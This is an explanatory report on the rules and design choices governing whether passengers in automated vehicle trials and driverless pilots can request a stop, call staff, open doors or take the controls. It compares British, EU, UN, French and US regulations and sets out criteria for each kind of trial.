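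The researchers divided the passenger's work into six stages: recognising the emergency, assessing it, deciding what to do, operating the vehicle's controls, communicating with others and dealing with the aftermath. A taxi driver normally does most of this. The Department for Transport found that disabled, older and younger passengers were the most likely to have serious difficulty without a driver.

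Passengers' needs often conflict with how current controls work. Blind and partially sighted passengers needed spoken guidance and audible alerts, so a touchscreen-only button may be no use to them. Deaf passengers needed visual information, which a voice call to staff does not provide. People who are uncomfortable with digital technology wanted physical buttons and intercoms. Neurodivergent passengers needed clear, structured instructions that did not overwhelm them, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden alarm.

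Some people might be able to press a button but hesitate to. Participants' fears of prejudice or misjudgement over their race, religion, gender or sexual orientation affected how willing they were to seek help. Threatening to exclude people for misuse could make them more hesitant.

The two-motion control in the 2019 proposal would be another obstacle for someone with limited strength or dexterity. The Zoox emergency door release might be one too, because the passenger has to pull a handle while pushing the door. If a passenger took four seconds rather than 1.5 to press a stop button, a car at 30 mph would travel 54 metres before it began to brake.

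The most common need in the study was for clear, accessible information about what was happening. Stop buttons were part of a less common need, getting out safely, along with manual door overrides and ramps. That makes sense for these scenarios, since passengers in a burning taxi need to get out as well as stop it.

The study recorded what participants said they needed rather than how fast they acted, so it cannot show how many people would manage to press a button in time. None of the six scenes showed the taxi about to hit something. Participants also had to be able to use public transport independently, so the sample left out some of the people who would find an emergency hardest. In a trial, a safety driver or attendant aboard could meet many of these needs, provided they knew before the ride who would need help.

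### What trains do differently

Pulling the alarm on a main-line train may not stop the train at once. A standard published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, describes an alarm that first alerts the driver, who can then keep the train moving or stop it somewhere safe. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Passenger alarm* lists the driver's override of the emergency brake among the subjects covered by technical requirements. If there is a fire on board, the override lets the driver leave a tunnel or bridge before stopping.

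The train stops automatically if it is at a platform, where stopping is safe and somebody may be caught in a door. It also stops if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm, which protects passengers if the driver is ill or distracted.

A trial car could work the same way for fires, fights and medical emergencies. Pressing the control would alert the safety driver or remote supervisor, who could choose a better stopping place, and the car would stop by itself if nobody responded. Zoox similarly has staff confirm the request, but the manual does not specify what the car does if they do not answer.

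The railway method is too slow for an imminent collision. If the car waited two seconds for the safety driver to acknowledge the alarm, it would travel 27 metres at 30 mph, the entire distance to the van. When a passenger sees the van and uses the stop control, it should apply the brakes first and let staff decide afterwards whether to release them.

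## What do the rules on trials and vehicle approval require?

The European Union requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to give passengers a way to request a stop. The UK recommends that passengers in its driverless pilots have a way to contact staff, but its rules for trials with a safety driver do not mention passenger controls. Neither the EU nor the UK gives passengers a right to steer or brake.

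Trial rules cover vehicles still under development and rely mainly on a trained person who can take over. Approval rules cover the design of a finished vehicle, while a service permit covers the company that carries passengers in it. A prototype may therefore lack the passenger stop button that the law requires in an approved robotaxi, even though the prototype is more likely to fail.

### British trials with a safety driver

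The Code of Practice for British trials is guidance, but it restates three legal requirements. A driver or operator must be "ready, able, and willing to resume control of the vehicle", the vehicle must be roadworthy, and the trial must have insurance. The UK government does not require a permit for trials that meet these conditions, so no permit application would routinely prompt officials to check which controls passengers can press.

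The November 2023 edition of the Code does not require a stop control for passengers or specify what staff must tell them before a ride. Its list of safety case subjects includes safety driver training and trial management, but not passenger behaviour. The government describes the list as a foundation to build on, so an organisation can add passenger intervention to its safety case, but nothing in the Code prompts it to.

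The government has since revised the Code. According to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the edition of 24 June 2026 simplifies and clarifies the requirements for safety drivers, makes terminology more consistent and updates contact details. None of these stated changes concerns passengers, but an organisation planning a trial should still work from the new edition, because any change to a safety driver's duties could affect who responds to a passenger's warning.

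Relying entirely on the safety driver is risky if the driver falls ill. Under the 2023 edition, if the safety driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the vehicle should bring itself to a safe stop as far as is reasonably possible. But if the driver faints while the automated driving system is working normally, nothing triggers that request. The vehicle continues unsupervised, and a passenger may be the only person who knows. The government suggests that organisations consider having a second safety driver and says they should monitor drivers' attention. Either measure would help, but a stop control in the back would let the passenger stop the vehicle directly.

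The Code also says little about recording what passengers do. The government recommends that trial vehicles record every intervention by the safety driver and when it happened, but does not mention interventions by passengers. The recorder should also capture steering and braking commands and show who or what was controlling the vehicle. If a front passenger pulled the wheel, these data might show that it moved but not who moved it. Interior video would show who did, but the government only asks organisations to consider using it.

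### British pilots without a safety driver

Since spring 2026, British pilot services have been able to apply to run with no safety driver, either in or outside the vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), guidance published on 31 March, treats these pilots as separate from trials under the Code. The scheme therefore does not require the remote operator with an override that the Code requires for a driverless trial, and a vehicle that needs someone to monitor it and intervene for safety is not eligible.

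A vehicle used in a pilot needs a vehicle special order, which exempts it from rules it cannot meet, and must be listed by the government as capable of driving itself. To carry passengers in a service resembling a taxi or bus, the operator is also expected to have an automated passenger service permit. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reports that the regulations for these permits took effect on 15 May 2026 and that a permit can last up to five years. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that a scrutiny committee drew them to the special attention of the House. These arrangements are provisional because the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is due to come into force in late 2027.

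Passengers get more attention here than in the Code. The Department for Transport tells operators to provide on-board safety information and "a means of obtaining remote support or communications". Operators must also tell passengers what to do in an emergency, and their safety plans should cover how staff will guide passengers "at times of concern", which could include when a passenger thinks the vehicle is about to crash.

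A stop control is optional, however. The closest item is a "panic button", which the department lists with cameras and staff training as safeguards an operator could include. It does not specify whether the button should stop the vehicle or call for help. An operator could meet the expectation of remote support with an intercom alone.

The department also limits remote assistance to advice, and asks operators for evidence on communication delays, backup procedures and response plans. Limiting staff to advice prevents them from steering over an unreliable link, but makes the system's response to a stop request more important.

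An operator's incident management plan should explain how first responders can enter a vehicle and stop it from moving, but there is no equivalent item on how someone already inside could stop it.

The department can still require a stop control in a particular pilot. Its guidance on passenger services is non-statutory, but it can attach binding conditions to each vehicle special order and permit, and can revoke a special order if the operator breaks its conditions. This flexibility is useful because a stop button is more valuable on a 30 mph road than on a 5 mph one, but it also means passengers in two British pilots could have quite different controls.

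There is a good case for using that power. TRL's *Driver Duties in Automated Passenger Services* assessed how easily other people or technology could replace each part of a driver's job, and rated 68 per cent of the duties as feasible to replace, 23 per cent as challenging and 9 per cent as impossible. The difficult duties included recognising when a vehicle needs to stop because of a problem with a passenger or outside the vehicle. A taxi driver will at least look up if a passenger shouts a warning, and passengers in a vehicle without a driver need some other way to get the same response.

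For now, many British pilot cars will probably still have a steering wheel. The Department for Transport expects that designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to gain approval under existing routes, because the approval rules do not yet accommodate them. A passenger in the front may therefore be able to reach a wheel with no employee aboard. The department's requirements for vehicles, operators and passenger services do not directly address that possibility. The department assesses whether interactions between the system and its users are safe, but it does not specify whether the vehicle should stop, resist the steering or ignore it when someone grabs the wheel.

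The scheme should produce better records of danger than the Code does. Permit holders must report a dangerous occurrence within 24 hours of learning about it if it could reasonably have led to a collision, even if nobody was hurt. They would have to report a passenger's stop that narrowly prevented a crash. A false alarm that caused no danger would not clearly fit any category, though the operator could choose to report it. Regulators might therefore learn about most useful stops but miss many needless ones, and so overestimate how often passengers are right to intervene.

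### The European Union's compulsory stop request

The clearest right for passengers comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which binds all EU member states. It governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis and shuttles on set routes. It does not cover trials of unapproved prototypes, and member states can still regulate how automated vehicles operate on their roads.

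The 2022 text requires an approved system to give occupants "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the fully automated vehicle". A passenger can therefore start a routine that the system would otherwise begin on its own after a failure. If the vehicle's safety concept includes a remote supervisor, occupants must have an audiovisual link to call that person as well as the means to request a stop.

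The compulsory stop, a minimal risk manoeuvre, is gentler than many passengers might expect. The vehicle should stop in the safest possible place and aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, a passenger who took 1.5 seconds to press the control would need about 3.2 seconds of warning to avoid a stationary van, even if the system braked immediately in its lane. With two seconds of warning, the car would hit the van at about 25 mph, compared with 19 mph under the hard braking considered earlier.

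The Commission allows harder braking after a severe failure, and separately requires the system to brake or steer in an emergency when it detects a risk of collision. Neither provision reliably helps this passenger. The system should already be braking if it has detected the van. If it has missed the van, it has not detected a failure either, so it may treat the passenger's request as an ordinary request to stop. The compulsory control therefore helps with a fire, an illness or a danger seen early, but is least useful when a passenger correctly believes a crash is imminent.

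Gentle braking protects people who are standing or not wearing seat belts. For vehicles designed to carry them, the Commission normally limits combined braking and cornering to 2.4 metres per second squared, though it allows more in an emergency. With the friction assumed for the Columbus shuttle, a passenger would stay on a smooth seat at that rate but slide off at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 10 mph takes about 4.2 metres at the lower rate and 2.5 metres at the higher one. For a slow shuttle, the protection is usually worth the extra distance.

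After a stop, the vehicle must not set off again until the system's own checks, a member of staff, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. If a passenger requested the stop because they feared hitting an obstacle that the system had not detected, the system could check itself, find no fault and drive on towards the obstacle. A trialling organisation that adopts the European stop request should therefore require a person to approve the restart.

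An attendant in an approved vehicle has only slightly more power than a passenger. The Commission's "on-board operator" can request the same minimal risk manoeuvre as a passenger but may not drive. After the vehicle has stopped, the operator can ask the system to move it somewhere better at up to 6 km/h, a power the 2022 text does not give passengers. In Las Vegas, that would have been fast enough to back the shuttle away from the lorry.

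The rules give passengers some protection against being trapped. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must have some way out of a stationary vehicle. If the safety concept includes a remote supervisor, that person must be able to open a powered door. These provisions support leaving a stopped vehicle, not forcing a door open while the vehicle is moving.

The European rules come closest to addressing passengers who take the controls of what the Commission calls dual mode vehicles. These vehicles have a driver's seat and can drive themselves or be driven by a person. The 2022 text allows them to switch between the two modes only at a standstill. A passenger who seized the wheel at 30 mph could not lawfully become the driver through an ordinary mode change, because an approved vehicle should not change modes while moving.

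This rule governs the vehicle's design rather than the passenger's conduct, and it does not specify what the car should do when somebody pulls the wheel. But manufacturers must describe how they protect the system against simple unauthorised operation and intervention, and must deal with foreseeable misuse and errors by occupants. They therefore have to consider both passengers who grab the wheel in fright and those who press the stop button out of curiosity.

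Vehicles without a full manual mode may allow someone to drive them for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre. Their speed is then limited to 6 km/h, and the person can use a remote control from up to 10 metres away, with the vehicle in direct sight. The system must normally keep monitoring for obstacles and help the person stop the vehicle. These limits would also suit an attendant's hand-held controller in a trial, since they allow a shuttle to be moved out of the way without letting anyone drive it at speed.

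The European Commission has already amended the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dated 3 March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 24 March and was mainly meant to allow approval of automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. According to a draft recital published by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, extending the rules beyond dual mode vehicles required changes to several definitions. The standstill rule is in one of the original definitions, so a manufacturer should check it against the amended text before relying on it.

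Even with these rights, a passenger may not know what the controls do. Manufacturers must write an operating manual with instructions for occupants, but the 2022 list of who must receive it includes owners, operators and authorities, but not occupants. A separate clause requires that occupants get adequate information wherever safe operation depends on it. The company running the service therefore has to turn the manual's instructions into a label, screen or briefing that passengers will see.

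### Global rules that are not yet in force

In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved rules that may eventually remove some of these national differences. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The vote did not bring the rules into force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the relevant agreement object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

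Britain's Department for Transport already uses an earlier draft, presented in March 2026, and assesses how the automated driving system and its users interact in pilot vehicles against section 6.2 of it. That draft still had unsettled wording in square brackets, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and the department warns that its own position may change. An operator that designs its cabin controls around the March draft may have to revise them.

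The UN rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them. This could produce better passenger controls, because a manufacturer would have to show that its design works for its own vehicle and route. It also gives an assessor more to judge. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but deciding whether frightened passengers will use it safely is much harder.

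France has focused on what people outside the vehicle may do. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding methodological document, describes remote intervention as giving instructions to the automated driving system, which continues to drive. Under French law, only an authorised person with a licence for that category of vehicle may do this. The ministry treats communication with passengers as a related function and discusses dividing such tasks among several people in a control centre.

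That division could delay help, because a person who answers a passenger but is not authorised to instruct the vehicle has to pass the warning to a colleague who is. A trial with a French-style control centre should either authorise the first person to order a stop or connect the passenger's stop control directly to the system. A direct control fits well with the French idea of an instruction, since the passenger asks for a stop and the system remains responsible for carrying it out safely.

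The United States has not yet settled its position on the global rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* seeks public views on a companion text, a global technical regulation, to inform that position. The notice places no duty on manufacturers and gives passengers no new control.

The controls differ between Waymo, Zoox and Tesla vehicles, which suggests that American regulators have left much of the design to the companies. However, Waymo files its passenger safety plan with California's utilities regulator.

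China may add its own rules. In January 2026, the Chinese representative described a national regulation based on the global draft but with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Two months later, the stoppage in Wuhan left some Apollo Go passengers temporarily stuck, so rules on getting out and reaching staff would address a problem China has already had.

### Where the rules differ

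The table compares the main texts as they stood in early October 2026. The British trial entry describes the November 2023 edition of the Code, and the European entry describes the original 2022 text.

| Rules | Legal force | Passenger's stop request | Taking the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Code for trials with a safety driver or operator | Guidance that restates legal duties | Not mentioned | Staff must be able to take control; passengers not mentioned |
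| British guidance for driverless pilots | Non-statutory for passenger services; conditions on each pilot are binding | Panic button suggested as an example; access to remote support expected | No specific rule for passengers |
| EU approval of fully automated vehicles | Binding | Mandatory | Dual mode vehicles change mode only at a standstill; no rule on a passenger's conduct |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not in force before the end of January 2027 | The March draft has a section on interactions with users | Depends on the same section and the manufacturer's safety case |
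| French document on remote intervention | Non-binding | Passenger communication treated as a function related to remote intervention | Remote staff instruct the system but do not drive |

The industry guidance on stop and call buttons fills part of the gap in the British rules, but a trialling organisation can ignore it without breaking the Code. The government's reliance on safety drivers makes sense for sudden hazards, because a trained person with a foot near the brake will usually act faster than a passenger with a button. It makes less sense when the safety driver is ill, distracted or outside the vehicle.

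No British or EU provision described here specifies how a moving vehicle should respond when a passenger pulls the wheel. The EU's standstill rule prevents an ordinary change of driver while the vehicle is moving, but a prototype's automated system may still disengage as soon as anyone uses the safety driver's override. The organisation running the trial has to find out beforehand whether its vehicle would do this, and decide whether to block the passenger's access to the controls, change the override or keep passengers out of the front seat.

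## In which trials should passengers be allowed to intervene?

Regulators have left much of this decision to the organisations that run trials and services. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to let manufacturers leave the brake pedal out of vehicles that no human will drive. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, the agency expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to direct such a vehicle to stop, but it does not prescribe one. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a footnote in which NHTSA "is taking no position at this time" on how passengers should do this or how the vehicle should respond.

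In nearly every trial, the organisation running it should let passengers warn staff and request a stop, but prevent them from taking the controls while the vehicle is moving. An organisation that sets no policy on intervention still takes a position in practice, because its vehicle will either respond or not when a passenger presses a button or pulls the wheel.

### The case for letting passengers act

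The case for letting passengers intervene has four premises: people have a right to protect their own lives, research participants have a right to withdraw at any time, prototypes can fail in unforeseen ways, and staff might be absent or unable to act. Each justifies giving passengers a different amount of control.

An absolute ban on passengers touching the controls would be wrong, because a passenger may need to stop the vehicle in an emergency. This happened in 2016 on an express bus with no automation, when its 64-year-old driver had a stroke on Japan's Tokyo Bay Aqua-Line. The bus hit a car and strayed onto the median strip, and a passenger stepped on the brake. The Japan Times (2016) reports that none of the roughly 30 passengers was injured.

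The right to protect oneself has limits, though. A passenger who swerves to avoid a van may hit a cyclist who had nothing to do with the danger. People also travel by train and plane without a brake of their own, but these have long safety records and usually carry a crew who would be in the same crash. A prototype has no such record, and a remote supervisor does not share the passenger's physical risk.

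The right to withdraw comes from research ethics. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last amended in 2024, allows participants in medical research to withdraw their consent "at any time without reprisal". The principle applies equally to vehicle trials, though most are not medical research. Unlike someone filling in a questionnaire, a passenger in a moving car cannot withdraw until the car has stopped somewhere they can get out.

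Participants have a right to withdraw, so they need a way to end the ride, although it would usually be enough for the vehicle to pull over within a minute or two. This right doesn't include steering, just as a patient can leave a drug trial but can't change the doses. Commuters on a pilot bus may never have agreed to take part in research, so they have at least as good a claim to be let off.

The World Medical Association also holds that researchers, never participants, are responsible for protecting participants, even those who have consented. A trialling organisation can offer a stop button as an extra safeguard, but it should not trial an unsafe prototype and rely on passengers to stop it.

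Passengers have a reason to intervene when a vehicle fails in a way that even a careful developer did not foresee. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about automated vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of American transport unions, quotes the letter in asking NHTSA to withdraw its brake proposal. The unions want to keep human operators on some vehicles, but the findings are NHTSA's. An ordinary adult can recognise a fire without understanding the software. A stop request would help if the car were driving towards the fire, but not if it were already blocking an ambulance.

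Staff can also be unable to help. Waymo told officials that its remote workers only advise its cars, and that the software can reject advice it rates as unsafe, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026). Remote workers can also give bad advice. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, attributes an incident in Austin to a remote assistant. The system had sent the assistant a question about whether a school bus had its signals on. The robotaxi then drove past the bus, which had stopped with its red lights on and stop signs out. A passenger looking through the windscreen could have seen those lights.

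### Objections and replies

Most alarms will be false, probably even in a prototype. This is a good reason to forbid acts that do serious harm when the passenger is wrong, but the earlier threshold rule still allows acts that do very little harm. The organisation running the trial can also make a mistaken stop less harmful by using seat belts and gentle braking at low speeds.

Giving passengers a mild option might also keep them from choosing a drastic one. Terken and Pfleging (2020) argue in *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users* that letting people influence an automated car may be wiser than leaving them to switch the automation off. However, nobody has shown that a stop button keeps frightened passengers from grabbing the wheel, and people in the Japanese simulator used the pedals and wheel instead of the switch-off button.

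Other road users have not agreed to bear the risk of a passenger's mistake. For *Self-driving but guided by people* (2023), Reed, Houghton and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people in the UK and held two workshops about an urban self-driving bus service. They found broad support for the principle that self-driving vehicles should protect all road users equally. If this principle also applies to passengers, they should not reduce their own risk by creating a greater one for someone else, such as a motorcyclist behind them.

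But those road users did not consent to sharing the road with the prototype either, and a passenger who stops it may save a pedestrian ahead. Stopping in the lane mainly endangers people behind, who can partly protect themselves by keeping their distance, whereas swerving endangers people in the next lane or on the pavement, who have no such protection.

The passenger may also be a child, drunk or unable to drive. Such passengers can still shout or press a button, and the automated driving system still steers during a requested stop. Inability to drive is therefore a reason to deny passengers the wheel, but not the stop control. Poor judgement is more of a problem, because the passenger has to decide whether stopping is a good idea.

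It is dangerous for two agents to steer at once, and even an orderly change of driver takes time. Banks, Shaw and Large review older experiments in which drivers took over from automation in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*. In one, drivers given eight seconds' notice drove about as well as they did manually. In another, they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, during which a car at 30 mph travels about half a kilometre. A passenger reaching across from the next seat is unlikely to do better than these drivers.

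Passengers should be able to decide that the car should stop, but the system should do the driving. A stop request of this kind fits well with Terken and Pfleging's three levels of vehicle control: strategic (destination and route), tactical (manoeuvres such as overtaking) and operational (steering and pedals). They would let users influence manoeuvres while the system keeps operational control and checks that it can carry out each request safely.

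Their examples involve one user, and they do not say what should happen with several. One passenger's request should be enough to stop a shared shuttle, because staff can restart a shuttle that stopped needlessly but cannot undo a crash. A single passenger should not be able to make the shuttle speed up or set off.

This approach does not justify grabbing the wheel. But if neither the system nor a person is steering, a passenger who takes the wheel is not competing with either for control.

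Whether passengers should be able to brake is harder to decide than whether they should be able to steer. AAMVA (2026), which represents vehicle licensing and law enforcement officials in the US and Canada, wants driverless vehicles to keep manual brake controls that take priority in emergencies, mainly so that first responders can control the vehicles, though it also mentions passengers. *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, gives the opposing argument that passengers could interfere with the system by pressing a pedal, accidentally or on purpose.

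A brake pedal has the advantage of working even if the software has not detected a hazard. But a passenger who stamps on it while the car is swerving round an obstacle uses up grip that the tyres need for steering. A stop control can provide most of this benefit if it brakes whether or not the system has detected a hazard, and lets the system limit the braking during a swerve.

Interventions can also distort the trial's measurements. Suppose a prototype approaches 1,000 stopped vehicles and would fail to brake for 10 of them, a failure rate of 1 per cent. Passengers stop the car on 60 approaches, including 8 of the 10 on which it would have failed. If the developer discards those 60, it will find 2 failures in 940 approaches, or 0.2 per cent, and the prototype will look almost five times safer than it is.

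The developer can reduce this error by keeping the interrupted approaches in its results and using the recorded data to simulate what the car would have done next. It can also repeat the situation on a track without passengers. The simulation may be wrong, so some information is still lost, but that does not justify removing the stop control. The World Medical Association holds that the search for knowledge never takes precedence over participants' rights and interests.

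### Who is competent to override the vehicle?

In *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a post on his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman asks how far an automated vehicle should let its occupants override its safety behaviour. Some of his examples involve stopping or getting out, such as a cabin fire, an attack of claustrophobia or a threatening fellow passenger. Others involve making the car move. A passenger might want to escape an attacker at a traffic light, or suspect that the police officer stopping the car is an impostor. In a wildfire, people might want to drive through heavy smoke that the car is programmed to avoid.

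A human driver can make these choices and is responsible for the consequences, but a driverless car may have nobody aboard who can take on that responsibility. Requiring a qualified driver and manual controls would solve this problem, but Koopman points out that it would undermine the benefits of automated vehicles for people who cannot drive.

If passengers may override the vehicle, somebody has to decide which of them are competent to do so. Koopman thinks an eight-year-old should probably not be able to get out of a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid school. A 14-year-old, however, might be mature enough to demand a stop if the car is driving into floodwater. A licensed adult may be drunk, and Koopman asks whether the car should then disable the override or whether the law should forbid drunk people from boarding a car that has one.

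Remote staff could judge each request, but he warns that they are expensive and may respond too slowly. A natural disaster could produce many urgent calls at once, and on New Year's Eve staff would have to work out which callers were drunk. He does not propose a solution, but he observes that failing to set a consistent policy is also a policy choice.

The problem is easier to manage if the competence required of passengers depends on the type of intervention. Requesting a stop only requires recognising that something may be wrong. Making a stationary car move requires judging who is nearby, and taking the wheel requires being able to drive.

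A drunk passenger should keep the stop control, because disabling it could leave them unable to stop the car in a fire, and a sensor might mistake a sober person for a drunk one. Trained staff should decide whether to move a stationary car or take it beyond its tested limits. That can be slow, as Doug Fulop found in San Francisco, but it is safer than leaving the decision to a terrified passenger.

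The system or staff must be able to delay a requested stop when stopping is obviously more dangerous than continuing. For example, if a passenger presses the stop button halfway across a level crossing, the car should clear the tracks before stopping.

### Six criteria

A trialling organisation should first ask who else can intervene and how quickly. A passenger's stop request is usually unnecessary when a safety driver has a foot near the brake, but not when a remote supervisor has to answer a call first. Pony.ai, a developer of automated cars, used an arrangement between these two in 2021, with nobody at the wheel but a safety operator in the passenger seat with a red stop button, according to Claims Journal's *Humans Emerge as Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups* (2021). The operator could stop the car quickly but could not use the button to steer around an obstacle.

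It should then check which controls passengers can reach, since a frightened person may ignore a rule or even force a stiffened wheel, as people did in Munich. Enforcing a ban on taking the controls is therefore mostly up to the trial's designers, who can disconnect the wheel or keep passengers out of the front seat.

The competence an intervention requires matters more than whether the passenger has a driving licence. If an organisation carries passengers who cannot see a hazard or press a button, it should provide another way to intervene, such as a spoken command or an attendant.

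Speed and traffic affect both the benefit and the risk of letting passengers stop the vehicle. A car at 30 mph has 36 times the kinetic energy it has at 5 mph, so preventing a crash matters much more. But a sudden stop on a fast road puts people behind in more danger. The benefit of a stop is smallest on a slow shuttle, where hard braking can still throw a standing passenger to the floor.

The maturity of the system affects how likely a passenger's alarm is to be right. In an early prototype, the stop control should brake the car promptly, because the system may have missed the hazard. In a mature service, the car should normally look for a safe place to pull over, because the earlier calculation found only a marginal benefit from stopping to avoid a crash. Passengers still need the control in case of fire or illness, and to end the ride.

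Finally, the organisation should consider the risk to people outside the vehicle, which can rule out an intervention even if it would help the passenger. The rules for the same car can therefore differ between an empty track, a quiet campus and a motorway.

### Which acts to permit

The table applies these criteria to an adult passenger. A dagger marks a verdict that an existing rule, recommendation or practice supports at least in part. The other verdicts follow from the criteria alone.

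| Arrangement | Speaking to staff | Calling a remote supervisor | Emergency stop request | Taking the controls | Opening a door or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track with a safety driver | Yes: a false warning does little harm | Yes, if there is one, but speaking is faster | Yes: there is no ordinary traffic behind | No: the safety driver is faster and may already be steering | Only when stopped†, and after staff have halted other test vehicles |
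| Research participant in the driver's seat | Yes†: the participant can also withdraw this way | Yes, if the researcher is outside the vehicle | Yes: the participant may see a real danger that nobody planned | Only on a closed track, with a staff override†; otherwise disconnect the controls | Only when stopped†, with staff guidance |
| Public-road car with a safety driver and passengers | Yes: the safety driver still decides what to do | Yes, if the safety driver does not respond | Yes; on fast roads, the control should alert the safety driver first | No, unless neither a person nor the system is driving | Only when stopped†, and on the side away from traffic |
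| Shuttle with an attendant | Yes: the attendant may be looking elsewhere | Yes, if the attendant is ill or cannot help | Yes†, with gentle braking to protect standing passengers | No: only trained staff should use the hand-held controller | Only when stopped† |
| Driverless car that still has a steering wheel | Not possible: there are no staff aboard | Yes†, for problems that allow time for a conversation | Yes†: nobody else aboard has a duty to act | No†: the passenger and the system could steer against each other | Only when stopped†, with staff advice if there is time |
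| Driverless vehicle with no driving controls | Not possible: there are no staff aboard | Yes†, for problems that allow time for a conversation | Yes†: it is the passenger's only fast way to act | Not possible; keep any hidden manual mode locked† | Only when stopped†, with staff advice if there is time |

Support for stop requests comes from the EU's approval rules and AVSC's recommendations, which cover finished vehicles but not prototypes with a safety driver. The conclusions about trials of those prototypes are therefore based on reasoning alone. AVSC accepts a call button as an alternative to a stop request, but it would be too slow in a trial with no staff aboard. British guidance on driverless pilots supports giving passengers a way to call staff.

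Waymo's and Tesla's rider rules support the ban on taking the controls. Jalopnik reports that NHTSA also thinks a manual control for passengers could create a safety risk through "intentional or unintentional misuse". The main opposing view is AAMVA's proposal to keep manual brakes. That proposal would be more persuasive for a vehicle with no stop control that works independently of hazard detection. Tesla already reserves the Cybercab's on-screen joystick for first responders.

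The verdicts on doors are based on Koopman's view that a vehicle should probably at least stop before it lets anyone out. If there is a fire, passengers are justified in leaving a stopped vehicle without waiting for staff, but not in jumping from a moving one.

The earlier rule that the brakes should come on first suits a prototype at 30 mph or less. On faster roads, a safety driver can usually judge sooner than the passenger whether a hard stop is worth the risk to following traffic, so the control should sound an alert and begin slowing the car gently. If the safety driver does not respond within a second or two, the car should continue to a stop.

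The exception for participants in the driver's seat applies only to those with no assigned duty to take over. It has a precedent in the Virginia and Austrian tests, where staff could override the participant.

### If the safety driver collapses

If the safety driver of a trial car faints at 30 mph while the automated driving system is still working, passengers should request a stop and leave the wheel alone. However, they may not notice that the driver has fainted. A bus usually drifts when its driver collapses, but the trial car will keep driving normally. An attentive safety driver may also sit still for long periods, so a passenger might only become suspicious after asking a question and getting no answer.

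Some Japanese buses now have an emergency stop that passengers can use if the driver is incapacitated. The law forbids anyone to use it otherwise. On a system made by Hino, passengers can press switches above the front row of seats, and the bus slows gradually to a halt, according to Bus News. A poster from the Japan Bus Association tells passengers to lift a cover and press the switch behind the driver's seat. An alarm sounds, and the bus makes an emergency stop about three seconds later. *A Study on Operation Method for Emergency Stop Switch* (Tanaka, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) examined how easy such switches are to press.

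The alarm's delay gives standing passengers time to hold on but, as with the railway alarm, it is too long when a crash is imminent. A trial should not copy the legal restriction either. An ordinary bus is left with nobody driving it only if the driver collapses, but a trial car's automated driving system may miss a hazard while the safety driver is well.

The situation is worse if the driver slumps onto the wheel and disengages the system, because nobody is driving. A stop control that only sends a request to the automated driving system may then do nothing. The trialling organisation should make the control work in manual mode too, and test this before the first passenger boards. If the control fails, a passenger in the front may brake and steer as a last resort. A passenger in the back should shout to any other staff aboard rather than climb forward.

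### If an eight-year-old rides alone

An eight-year-old should not ride alone in a prototype, even with a parent's permission. The World Medical Association allows research on people who cannot consent only if it is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. It also tells researchers not to recruit especially vulnerable people if they can do the research with others. Adults can test whether a prototype stops for a van, so researchers do not need to use a child.

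Pilot passenger services are a harder case because they may eventually replace buses that children already use alone. Koopman notes that some American high schools rely on public transport, so automated buses will carry passengers under 18. He raises the possibility of training or a "rider license" for people who use override controls. Training would help, but a licence could exclude the children and disabled people who most need the service.

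A child, like any other passenger, should be able to press the stop control if a crash is imminent. The operator should also respect a child's wish to get out. The World Medical Association similarly says that when research participants cannot give consent but can express a preference, researchers should seek their agreement and respect their dissent. In a car, this means ending the ride somewhere safe, which rules out the side of a dual carriageway.

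A member of staff should come on the line immediately, contact the child's parent or carer, and keep talking to the child until a responsible adult arrives. The door should normally stay closed until then. But if there is smoke in the cabin, the child must be able to open the door as soon as the car has stopped, so an ordinary child lock would be dangerous.

There is little evidence on whether an eight-year-old could manage this, because the children in the Department for Transport's virtual-reality study were with their parents. A service is not ready to carry an eight-year-old alone if its staff may take a minute to answer.

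### If the machine is really a hidden driver

In some experiments, including the test-track studies in Virginia and Gothenburg, researchers hide a human driver and tell participants that the car is driving itself. This lets researchers study how people react to automation without a working automated car, but the participants have consented to something other than what is really happening.

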